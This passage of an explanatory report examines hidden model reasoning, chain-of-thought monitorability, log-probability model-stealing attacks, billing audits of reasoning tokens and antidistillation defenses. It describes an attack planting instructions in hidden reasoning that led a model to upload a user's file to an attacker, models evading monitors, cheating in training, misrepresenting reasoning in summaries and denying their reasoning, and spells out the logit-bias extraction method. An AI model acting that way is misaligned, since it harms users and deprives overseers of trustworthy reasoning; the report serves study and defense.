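Hiding the reasoning caused only part of this exposure. Of the 704 items that the researchers recovered from genuine sessions, 640 also appeared in the visible conversation, where a careful user could have found them. Users could protect the other 64 only by deleting the blocks altogether. A provider could have avoided this problem by keeping the reasoning on its own computers, which would have hidden it just as well, so the problem comes more from the encrypted blocks than from secrecy.

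Panfilov and colleagues also showed that an attacker can plant, in a shared session, a block of hidden reasoning that contains a malicious instruction. A model that later reads the block treats the instruction as its own earlier thinking. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a script that edited a presentation as requested but also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server. The visible conversation contained no trace of the instruction.

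Tying blocks to their conversations makes such attacks harder but creates work for legitimate developers, who often shorten the early parts of a long conversation to save money. With GPT-6.2, the API discards all the reasoning after any point where a developer replaces old messages with a summary, trims a tool's output or changes the settings. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model must then think again, which takes longer, costs more and can lead to worse answers. OpenAI advises developers to add to a conversation without changing what is already there, and provides a tool for compressing conversations.

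Companies that run agents lose the early warning that O'Shei describes, even though they pay for the hidden reasoning. They can still watch what their agents do and block dangerous actions, such as deleting a database. But an agent's actions often look harmless until the last one, and the plan that connects them may appear only in the reasoning.

The summaries are a poor substitute for the full reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues found a considerable number that misrepresented it, though they don't give a rate. In one case, the summary described Claude Opus 4.8 working methodically through a geometry problem. According to the decoded trace, the model first recognised the problem from a well-known competition and stated the answer, and only then tried to derive it. A teacher would want to know that, as would a company deciding whether to trust the model with an unsolved problem.

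### What outside researchers lose

Safety researchers value reasoning traces because of how language models work. Nearly all language models use the Transformer design, in which each token passes through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it again. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model must use its written reasoning as working memory when a task needs a long enough chain of steps. People can usually follow this reasoning because models learn to write from human text.

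Readable reasoning gives a monitor, which may be a person or another model, a chance to notice bad intentions before they lead to actions. Korbak and colleagues report that when models cheat in training or obey malicious instructions on a website, their reasoning often makes this explicit, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Traces also show when a model suspects it is being tested, or when a test is faulty. In December 2025, OpenAI found that monitors that inspected reasoning caught far more misbehavior than those that saw only outputs, according to Blockchain News (2026).

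Monitoring a model's written reasoning has serious limits. A model can do simple harmful things without writing out any reasoning, and even on a hard task, what it writes may look harmless while the reasoning that would reveal the harm stays in its activations. Harmless-looking reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe, even though a written plan to cheat is strong evidence that something is wrong.

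Outsiders can study the traces of open models, but they can't check whether the findings hold for the closed models that most people use. Much of what they know about closed models came from the flaw in the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues needed that flaw to discover the inaccurate summaries, the leaked passwords, and that some GPT models reason in fragments that are hard to read. The companies were right to fix it, since criminals could have used it too, but the fix also removed a method that independent researchers had used to find real faults.

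Reasoning may be becoming less reliable as evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offered reassurance that models had little ability to shape their reasoning on purpose. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is better at this. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found monitors were substantially worse at detecting misbehavior from its reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* linked the model's reduced openness to a new technique that improved its performance, but OpenAI says the technique has little or nothing to do with the decline in detection.

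OpenAI says Astra evaded its monitors mostly in tests where testers told it to, and that the model is less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. Both statements may well be true, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result that reflects badly on its product. But researchers can't find out whether Astra hides anything without being told to unless they can read its reasoning in ordinary use.

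### The case for keeping reasoning private

OpenAI cited competition when it first hid a model's reasoning in 2024. It also argued that the reasoning is useful for monitoring only if the model can write it freely, without being trained to make it look acceptable.

The second reason is the best argument for secrecy. If customers could read all of the model's reasoning, some would publish the most offensive, foolish or alarming passages, and the developer would be tempted to train the model not to write them. Such training can remove the words "Let's hack" without removing the intention, so a monitor reading the reasoning would not detect it. Because of this danger, Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether developers should show reasoning to users, though they want more people to study it.

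Hiding a model's reasoning can also keep dangerous information from users. Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 about cars that are easy to steal, and told it to include only advice for manufacturers in its answer. The answer was harmless, but the hidden reasoning discussed the methods thieves use. A developer that showed such reasoning would have to censor it, either by filtering the text or by training the model not to think about the subject. That training could again make the reasoning less honest.

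The argument works only if the developer leaves the reasoning alone. OpenAI has committed to avoiding direct training pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models, Blockchain News reports. Secrecy makes this commitment easier to keep but harder for outsiders to check. A developer could also still break it by mistake. Panfilov and colleagues cite a May 2026 investigation by OpenAI researchers into the consequences of accidentally grading a model's reasoning during training. Developers also have motives other than avoiding embarrassment for shaping the reasoning, such as making it shorter and therefore cheaper.

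Besides hiding the reasoning from users, developers train the model to keep it secret, which could affect the model's honesty on other subjects. A model that replies "I can't share that" is open about withholding something, but one that denies having reasoned, or invents a tidier account, is deceiving the user. Careless training could reward all three replies equally because they all protect the secret. Korbak and colleagues describe one way the effect could spread. A model usually produces its reasoning and its answers with many of the same weights, so training aimed at the answers can also change the reasoning.

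A developer could measure this by comparing how often versions of the model from just before and just after the secrecy training make false statements or conceal their own mistakes on unrelated tasks. The decrease in Astra's monitorability is not a substitute for that comparison, because too much else changed between the two models.

### Showing the reasoning to chosen evaluators

The arguments for hiding a model's reasoning apply mainly to showing it to everyone. An evaluator who reads it under a confidentiality agreement won't post the embarrassing parts online, so the developer is under less pressure to train the model not to produce them.

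An evaluator would also need too few traces to be of much use to someone trying to copy the model. A thousand traces of 12,000 tokens each come to 12 million tokens, less than a third of one percent of the dataset DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. The evaluator would still have to keep them secure, since Zhang and colleagues got measurable gains from only 10,000 examples.

Developers have already given some evaluators this access. In a 2025 joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research studied the raw reasoning of the company's models and reported the same kind of barely readable passages that Panfilov and colleagues later found. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, had access to GPT-5's reasoning traces when it evaluated the model in August 2025. So the access is practical, at least when the developer chooses the evaluator and the terms.

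It answers most of the objection about testing, but much less of the objection about use. Evaluators mostly see a model doing test tasks, often for a few weeks before release. The passwords that Panfilov and colleagues found came from real work by people who didn't know anything was wrong, and a test might never have reproduced those conditions. With customers' consent, a developer could remove personal data from a random sample of reasoning from ordinary use and let an evaluator read it. That would also show whether the model behaves differently when it isn't being tested.

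Panfilov and colleagues would go further. Competition aside, they think it would be better for safety if many users read raw reasoning than if a few specialists did, and they suggest that providers consider no longer encrypting the reasoning of older models. This would hurt the developer less than opening the newest models, because a copy of an old model adds little to what anyone can already download. Embarrassing reasoning from an old model could still influence how the developer trains its next one, so the proposal only partly addresses Korbak and colleagues' worry.

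None of this helps an operator whose agent is going wrong now. The provider could run a monitor on the hidden reasoning and warn the operator when it finds something suspicious, such as a plan to ignore an instruction. A warning of a few words would be almost useless for training a rival model. The operator would have to trust the provider's monitor, but an evaluator with access to the raw reasoning could check how often it misses something.

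## Withholding the data customers need to check the service

A customer who buys answers through an API has to trust the provider about which model produced them and how many tokens it used. Log probabilities would let the customer check the model cheaply, and the reasoning text would let the customer count the tokens. Many providers withhold both, at least partly to make their models harder to copy. Providers can block the known attacks that use log probabilities and still let customers check the model. The token count on the bill is harder to check unless someone outside the company sees the reasoning.

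### How log probabilities reveal a model's design

The extraction attack described earlier exploits a model's last step. If h is the internal list of numbers, d its length and ℓ the list of raw token scores, then

ℓ = Wh

where the matrix W has a row for every token but only d columns. All outputs therefore lie in a space of at most d dimensions. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, call this space the model's image.

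Take a toy model with three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", and d = 1. Now h is a single number. If W is the column (2, 1, −3), the scores are 2h, h and −3h. The customer doesn't see these scores. Log probabilities are the scores minus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. But the constant is the same for all three tokens, so it disappears when the customer subtracts one log probability from another:

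| Hidden value h | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" | "yes" minus "no" | "no" minus "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.32 | −1.32 | −5.32 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −0.52 | −1.02 | −3.02 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −1 | −5.02 | −4.02 | −0.02 | −1 | −4 |

The gap between "no" and "maybe" is four times the gap between "yes" and "no" for every prompt. If d were 2, the two gaps could vary independently, so the customer can infer from the fixed ratio that d is 1. The customer can also infer the relative spacing of W's entries, but not their size, because doubling W and halving h would give the same outputs.

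A real vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, and in 2023 OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely. Attackers could get the rest through logit bias, a setting that adds a number to the scores of chosen tokens. Customers use it to forbid a word or steer the model's choice of words. An attacker instead adds a large bias B to four unlikely tokens, which lifts them into the top five beside R, the token that was already the most likely. If y is the log probability that the API returns, the true difference between the scores of token i and token R is

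ℓ_i − ℓ_R = y_i − y_R − B

An attacker who learns the scores of four tokens per request needs 25,000 requests to recover the scores of the whole vocabulary for one prompt. Measuring d takes fewer requests per prompt, because the attacker needs the scores of only slightly more than d tokens.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues used this method on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. They measured the width of a small model called ada (1,024) for about $1 and recovered its final matrix for about $4. Measuring the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting those models' final matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish those of GPT-3.5.

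Finlayson and colleagues, working separately, did publish an estimate for GPT-3.5. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs and found between 4,600 and 4,650 independent directions. They guessed that the model's width was 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only make a model look wider than it is. The guess is reasonable, but it is correct only if about 500 outputs were corrupted. They also inferred, by comparing GPT-3.5 with other models of that width, that it uses around 7 billion parameters at a time.

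None of this gets a rival close to a working copy. The attack recovers only the last layer because the steps before it are not linear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of losing that layer. Finlayson and colleagues say that knowing the width doesn't help a competitor improve its own model. Distillation is a more serious concern. Log probabilities are richer training material for a student model than text because they include the probabilities the teacher model assigned to alternative tokens, as well as the token it chose.

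### What providers removed

In 2023 OpenAI stopped customers from combining log probabilities with "echo", a setting that returned the prompt along with the answer. The combination had let customers get log probabilities at every position in a text they supplied, so one long request could replace many short ones.

In December 2023, Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. According to the post that accompanied the paper, Google changed its API after the usual 90 days and OpenAI changed its API on March 3, 2024. Anthropic's API had never offered logit bias, so the attack didn't work on its models.

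After OpenAI's change, the bias still affected which token the model picked but no longer altered the log probabilities that the API returned, a user reported in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's developer forum. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another user noticed that the API now gave the top 20 log probabilities instead of the top five. The change therefore gave most customers more information than before and removed the step that attackers depended on. But it hurt people who had used the bias to look up particular tokens. Someone sorting documents into rare categories, for instance, could no longer see the probability of a category outside the top 20.

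More recent withdrawals have been broader. Users reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that several GPT-5 models reject requests for log probabilities with an error message that reasoning models don't support them, although GPT-5.1 still returned some. Google introduced log probabilities on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025, and Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, presented them as a way for developers to see why Gemini chose one word over another. Users later wrote in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had stopped working overnight on the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. These user reports show what changed but not why. The companies may fear copying, or the feature may be awkward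 to support on newer systems.

### Detecting unannounced changes

Customers can also use the numbers that leak a model's design to detect changes to the model. Suppose the toy model's provider retrains it and W becomes (2, 1.2, −3.2). The ratio between the two gaps rises from 4 to 5.5, so the customer knows that the last layer has changed. If the provider only adds a hidden instruction before every prompt, h changes, which changes the log probabilities, but the ratio stays at 4.

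Finlayson and colleagues proposed checking real models this way. If the outputs change but the image doesn't, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A changed image suggests full fine-tuning. They tested the idea on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published snapshots from training. An output from one snapshot fitted only that snapshot's image, not those of the snapshots just before and after it. They concluded that providers might prefer to keep the leak as a service to customers. But the method needs the scores of a large part of the vocabulary, and OpenAI's 2024 change stopped attackers from collecting those scores.

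*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for changes to a model that needs only the few log probabilities an API returns when no logit bias is applied. Customers have good reasons to want such a test, because a provider may substitute a compressed version of a model to save money or a lighter model at busy times, and an insider may tamper with it. In 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot ran on the social network X with altered system prompts on three occasions. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the other. Regulators could also use such a test, because they assess a model once and then assume that the provider keeps serving it.

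Comparing the numbers from two days directly doesn't work, because identical requests give slightly different log probabilities. The computation depends on which other customers' requests the server processes at the same time, and on which hardware it uses. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They repeat this N times in each of two periods. If a token is missing from one reply's list, they give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher. For each token i they then calculate the average in each period, ā_i⁽¹⁾ and ā_i⁽²⁾. The test statistic is the average distance between them over all n tokens:

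S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i⁽¹⁾ − ā_i⁽²⁾|

If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.40 to −1.30, S is (0.12 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.11. To test whether chance could explain 0.11, the researchers pool the 2N replies, shuffle them into two random groups many times, and calculate S for each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an S at least as large as the real one. If hardly any shuffles reach 0.11, the model or the system running it has probably changed.

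To measure how well this works, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models. They fine-tuned some on 1 to 512 examples, deleted weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They compared their test with two that use only text. One asks 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compares the scores. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares the wording of replies to 25 prompts. The detection score in the table is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher S, or the test's equivalent of S, than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5. Costs are for one sample an hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

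| Method | Detection score | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for log probabilities and algebra questions overlap, so the difference in their overall scores may be chance. The methods differ more clearly in how small a change they can detect. Log probabilities reliably revealed the deletion of about a thousandth of a model's weights, while the algebra questions required the deletion of a sixteenth and Model Equality Testing required half. Log probabilities also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a popular kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far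 as one ordinary step.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each one provider's service for one model, for more than four months. They used a much stricter rule than in the laboratory because nobody could tell them when a real change had happened. They flagged a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1 means token probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this rule would miss many of the small changes that the laboratory test detected.

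Even so, it flagged 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, but none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the 37 involved models with public weights, though most of the monitored endpoints hosted such models. Anyone can download those weights, but a hosting company could still serve an altered version.

No provider has confirmed any of the 37 flagged changes. The researchers asked four companies about some of the earlier ones. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. A flagged change can also be harmless. At a provider called Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the software that splits text into tokens. The test is best used to help customers decide when to run a fuller and more expensive check.

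Most endpoints don't return log probabilities, so customers can't use checks that require them. Chauvin and colleagues sent a request to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23 percent) returned log probabilities.

An individual business loses less than the price difference suggests. It could ask the algebra questions once a day instead of every hour for about $14 a year and would still notice large changes. Anyone who wants to monitor the whole market loses more. Asking the algebra questions hourly for all 189 endpoints would cost about $63,000 a year, compared with $26 for log probabilities. An earlier public project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

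### Charging for reasoning that customers can't count

Hiding a model's reasoning to prevent distillation also hides most of what the customer pays for. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes the record of one request to OpenAI's o4-mini, a word problem about a ship. The bill was for 2,950 tokens, of which 326 were the visible answer and 2,624 were hidden reasoning. OpenAI and Google both state that they charge for reasoning tokens. The customer can count the tokens in the answer but must rely on OpenAI's count of the reasoning tokens.

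Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* that o4-mini used about 25 reasoning tokens for each token of its answers, and o3-mini about 46. Large users can therefore spend a lot on text they never see. One run of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Wang and colleagues calculate that if reasoning made up 60 percent of that cost, overstating the number of reasoning tokens by 30 percent would add about $12,000 to the bill.

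A dishonest provider could report more tokens than the model wrote. It could also pad the reasoning with repeated passages or text from other documents, adding tokens that don't help produce the answer. More subtly, it could add a hidden instruction to think in as many steps as possible. The model would then write every token on the bill, and even a customer who could read the reasoning might not object to it. A provider whose service uses several cooperating agents has more ways to inflate the bill, such as unnecessary calls to a model or long messages between agents. A provider could also report the correct number of tokens but charge for an expensive model while running a cheaper one.

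These papers show that overbilling is possible, but none reports a case of it; the researchers created the inflated reasoning in their experiments. There is a little evidence in the providers' favor. When Panfilov and colleagues decoded hidden reasoning in July 2026, most of their transcripts were about as long as the provider had reported. They would have been consistently shorter if the provider had been adding tokens to the count. This comparison was a check on the transcripts, not an audit of bills. It can't rule out padding, and customers can no longer repeat it.

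### Committing to a token count

Even an honest provider can't prove that its bills are right without showing the reasoning. In *CoIn*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), from the same University of Maryland group, designed a system to address this, using hashes and an auditor whom both sides trust. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Changing the data changes the code, and nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same one.

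The provider first divides the reasoning into blocks of, say, 256 tokens. The 2,624 tokens in the o4-mini example would make eleven blocks. The provider then turns each token, and each whole block, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning. The auditor chooses the model that produces the embeddings, so the provider can't pick one that works in its own favor. To make a token's fingerprint, the provider joins the token's embedding to its block's embedding.

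Next, the provider hashes every fingerprint and adds copies of the last hash until the total is a power of two, here 4,096. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 2,048, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains after twelve rounds. The provider sends the root to the auditor. The root reveals nothing useful about the reasoning, but the provider can no longer change any fingerprint without changing the root.

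A customer who doubts the bill picks a block and some random positions in it. For each position, the provider provides the fingerprint and the twelve neighboring hashes needed to recalculate the root. If the result matches the root the auditor already holds, the fingerprint was in the tree from the start.

A match proves that the provider committed to something at that position before it knew which positions the customer would choose. This catches a provider that invents a number without any tokens to go with it. But a match doesn't prove that the model wrote the token. A provider could paste in an old document, hash it with everything else, and pass every check.

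CoIn therefore adds a test of meaning. One small neural network scores how well the sampled tokens fit their block, and another scores how relevant the block is to the answer. The auditor starts with 30 percent of the blocks and adds one at a time if the scores are too low. If the reasoning still hasn't passed after every block has been checked, the auditor flags the bill, and the customer can ask the provider to show the original text.

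The best version caught 94.7 percent of inflated bills on average, but only when the researchers had added three fake tokens for every real one. With one fake token for every ten real ones, it caught 40.1 percent. Sun and colleagues reply that a provider has less reason to cheat by small amounts. That is doubtful, since a provider with many customers could earn a great deal from an extra 10 percent, which might go unnoticed, while quadrupling its token counts would probably be caught.

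The network that compares blocks with answers also wrongly rejected about 12 percent of genuine blocks, partly because real reasoning contains false starts and digressions. A single failed audit is therefore weak evidence of fraud, but many audits together could be much stronger evidence. For example, if honest bills failed 10 percent of the time, a hundred audits of an honest provider would produce about ten failures, while the same number of audits of a provider that padded every bill by a tenth would produce about forty.

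CoIn protects the reasoning fairly well. With blocks of 256 tokens, an audit of an honest bill exposed the embeddings of 38 percent of blocks and less than 4 percent of the tokens. When Sun and colleagues used a language model to rebuild the text from these, it recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording. Even rebuilt reasoning can help train a student model, but an auditor would see too few traces for this to matter much.

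CoIn's main weakness is that it needs the provider's cooperation. The provider calculates the fingerprints and builds the tree, and a provider that wants to cheat has no reason to install the system. Wang and colleagues, who include most of the people behind CoIn, later wrote that such cryptographic checks offer little assurance when the provider controls the whole process. CoIn also can't detect when a model generates more reasoning than necessary, because the extra tokens are genuine and relevant.

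Wang and colleagues tried estimating the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer instead. Their system, PALACE, is a small language model trained on examples with known reasoning lengths. One version came within 33 percent of the true length for 88 percent of general questions, but for only about 60 percent of mathematical, programming and medical ones. These estimates are too imprecise to dispute a single bill. The errors partly cancel out over a whole set of questions, and the same version's totals were wrong by 5 to 17 percent. A customer could use PALACE to notice a bill that had doubled, but not one that was 5 percent too high.

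PALACE can run each audit without the provider's help, but it must first be trained on sample reasoning from the provider. If the provider pads those samples the way it pads its bills, PALACE will learn to treat the padded length as normal.

### Which restrictions stop copying

An attacker can still extract a model's last layer if the provider removes log probabilities but keeps logit bias. The attacker raises the bias on a token until the model picks it, and the bias needed shows how far behind that token's score was. Carlini and colleagues' best method took 3.7 requests for each score, compared with a quarter of a request when the API returned five log probabilities, so the attack needs about fifteen times as many requests. Removing logit bias, or separating it from the returned log probabilities as OpenAI did, is far more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover a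 model's full outputs without logit bias. Customers who only want to forbid certain words could use a list of blocked tokens, which doesn't allow the attack.

Even without the bias, log probabilities can reveal the number format of a model's scores. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed that the 20 values from a single request are enough to identify it. They found that GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and GPT-4o a 16-bit one. This is of little use to a rival, but customers might want to know it because a coarser format can be a sign that the provider is saving money on computation.

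Distillation is the best remaining reason to withhold log probabilities, and separating them from the bias does not address it. But someone copying a model needs them in bulk, while a customer checking for changes needs them for only one token an hour. A provider could return them only for the first token of a reply, for up to 24 requests a day from each account. Even someone with 24,000 fraudulent accounts, the number in the campaigns Anthropic reported, would get log probabilities for only 576,000 tokens a day. At that rate, it would take decades to collect them for as many tokens as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, and they would cover only the first token of each reply.

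Reasoning models complicate this proposal because their hidden reasoning differs each time, which changes the log probabilities of the first visible token. The provider would have to let customers switch the reasoning off for the check, or customers would have to average over many more replies. A dishonest provider could also recognize the checks and send them to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues think this would create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would do more damage than admitting to an update.

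Some restrictions hinder checking without any obvious effect on copying. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Chauvin and colleagues' check uses only one output token. The minimum would not hinder someone distilling the model, who wants long answers. OpenAI's motive is unknown, and the harm was small, since paying for 16 tokens raises the yearly cost of hourly checks from $0.14 to about $1.70.

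A provider can keep the reasoning secret from customers and still let an auditor count the tokens they are billed for. It could print a hash of the full reasoning on every bill. An auditor bound by confidentiality would later choose bills at random, ask for the reasoning behind them, confirm that it matches the hashes, and count the tokens. If 5 percent of bills were false, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one. Unlike CoIn's neural networks, the auditor could read the text and see padding directly. But a matching hash would show only that the text hadn't changed since the bill was issued. The auditor would still need evidence that the advertised model produced it, which a secure enclave could supply.

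## Altering answers to make copying harder

A provider can give copyists less to train on by hiding reasoning or withholding log probabilities. It could instead return the text but alter it so that a model trained on it learns badly. In principle, this would let customers see a full reasoning trace again. But a provider often can't tell copyists from honest customers, so everyone gets the altered text unless the provider singles out suspects.

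### Noise in a classifier's probabilities

Earlier defenses of this kind protected classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Given a photo, a classifier might return "husky" with a probability of 0.90, "wolf" with 0.09 and "cat" with 0.01. Most customers only want the word "husky". The small numbers help someone copy the model, as log probabilities do, because they show that the model rates huskies as much closer to wolves than to cats. A provider can distort them by adding noise, but too much noise also changes the top answer.

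Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, propose testing whether such a defense lowers the copy's accuracy more than the original's. If both lose the same amount, the provider might as well sell a worse model. They add that copyists can learn to undo noise that depends only on the input, which is a reason to calculate the noise from something the copyist can't see.

### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, designed a defense for reasoning traces. A language model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities, and antidistillation sampling shifts those probabilities towards tokens that would harm a student. Each token's new probability is proportional to

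exp( log p(token) / τ + λ Δ(token) )

Here p is the teacher's ordinary probability for the token, given the text so far. The temperature τ is a common setting that controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens. Δ estimates how much training on the token would harm a student, and λ is the weight the provider gives that harm. If λ is zero, the model writes as usual.

Suppose a model is choosing between three tokens, with τ = 1. The numbers here are invented:

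| Token | Harm Δ | Probability at λ = 0 | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | −1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| "then" | 1 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| "fiber" | 4 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

At λ = 0.5, the model mostly swaps one sensible word for another, which a reader wouldn't notice. At λ = 1, it writes a nonsensical word 30% of the time.

The provider doesn't know which student a copyist will train, so it estimates Δ with a small model of its own, called the proxy. Let θ be the proxy's weights and ℓ(θ) its error on a set of reasoning traces kept aside for this purpose. One small training step on a token changes the weights to θ⁺, and the harm is the resulting increase in error:

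Δ(token) = ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ)

Calculating this directly would be too slow to be practical, because the provider would have to train and retest the proxy for every token in the vocabulary each time the teacher generated a token.

Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For a small step, Δ is proportional to the inner product of two gradients, ∇ℓ(θ) and ∇log p(token; θ). The same product measures how fast the token's log probability rises as the proxy's weights move in the direction that increases its error. The provider can therefore make two copies of the proxy in advance, one nudged a small distance ε in that direction and the other nudged the opposite way. With g = ∇ℓ(θ), the estimate is

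Δ(token) ≈ [ log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ − εg) ] / 2ε

A token scores high if the worsened copy assigns it a higher probability than the improved copy does, because training on it would make a student more like the worsened copy. Running each copy once scores every token in the vocabulary. If the proxy is about half the teacher's size, running both copies roughly doubles the computation needed to generate each answer.

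The researchers tested antidistillation sampling on a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student with 3 billion, from a different model family than the proxy. On school mathematics problems, the method lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90 to 89 percent and the student's from 65 to 56. Raising the temperature until the teacher was equally inaccurate did not lower the student's accuracy. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the teacher scored 72 percent and the student 52 without the method. With it, the teacher's score fell by about 4 points and the student's fell to as little as 40 percent.

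Both results easily pass Ullah and Khojasteh's test, but a student at 56 percent has still learned a lot. The researchers had to let the teacher's accuracy fall to about 70 percent to make the mathematics student no better than it was before distillation. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10 percent relative loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept. They also found that a student's disadvantage at such settings almost vanished after reinforcement learning. Kolter (2025), one of the method's inventors, called it "not a practical approach yet" in a talk also titled *Antidistillation Sampling*. He expected that copyists could get around the method by filtering the text.

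The published samples show what a customer would read. In one, from a setting where the teacher scored 71 percent, the model responded to a question about a painter's sales by repeating the word "fiber" and writing that the model's main role was to provide XML-RPC requests, a way for programs to call each other. It then worked out the correct total of $1,200. At a milder setting, almost all of the reasoning was readable, though a problem about a girl saving for a wallet produced a stray phrase about "Stingy Betty."

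### Rewriting the reasoning afterwards

A provider can avoid most of the damage to its answers by letting the model finish before changing anything. In the method of Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, a second language model rewrites the finished trace, with instructions to keep the answer correct and the text coherent. Let S be a student trained on the original traces and S′ one trained on the rewritten ones. Let T and T′ be the teacher before and after rewriting. The provider wants

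Acc(S) − Acc(S′) > δ  and  Acc(T) − Acc(T′) ≤ ε

where Acc is accuracy, δ is a large loss for the student and ε a small one for the teacher.

In the simplest version, researchers instruct the second model in ordinary language to make the trace less useful for training. A more elaborate version searches for better instructions. One model generates several, the researchers train proxy students on traces rewritten under each, and the model uses the students' scores to generate new ones. Ma and colleagues report that this cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3 percent, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more accuracy, possibly because they were better at learning the corrupted reasoning.

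### Making the changes hard to notice

A copyist who notices damaged traces can discard them, so some researchers have tried to make the damage less visible. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) argue for changing only a few positions in each trace. They prove that if a provider adds noise of total variance σ² to the model's scores at each of k positions, the expected statistical distance from normal output is at most kσ²/2, so halving the number of altered positions halves this limit.

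The paper's own method, TraceGuard, deletes sentences from the model's reasoning trace instead of adding noise. Earlier research had found that the sentences in which a model plans or corrects itself have an unusually strong influence on what follows. Many of them begin with words such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alright", so TraceGuard searches for those words and removes the sentences, leaving the final answer unchanged. The table gives results in percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. The last column measures how much the meaning of the traces changed.

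| Defense | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 20.9 | none |
| Antidistillation sampling, weakest setting | 60.0 | 16.2 | 0.51 |
| Antidistillation sampling, strongest setting | 46.9 | 14.3 | 0.61 |
| TraceGuard, up to 10 sentences | 66.9 | 18.2 | 0.20 |
| TraceGuard, up to 50 sentences | 66.9 | 15.8 | 0.27 |

At its strongest setting, TraceGuard harmed the student nearly as much as antidistillation sampling did, without reducing the teacher's accuracy. But it removed about 35 percent of the text, which a copyist might still notice. The shortened traces were harder for a separate language model to predict than the originals, with an average perplexity of 4.5 compared with 3.3. Traces from antidistillation sampling had a slightly lower average perplexity than the originals, but their scores varied much more.

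### Protection depends on how the copyist works

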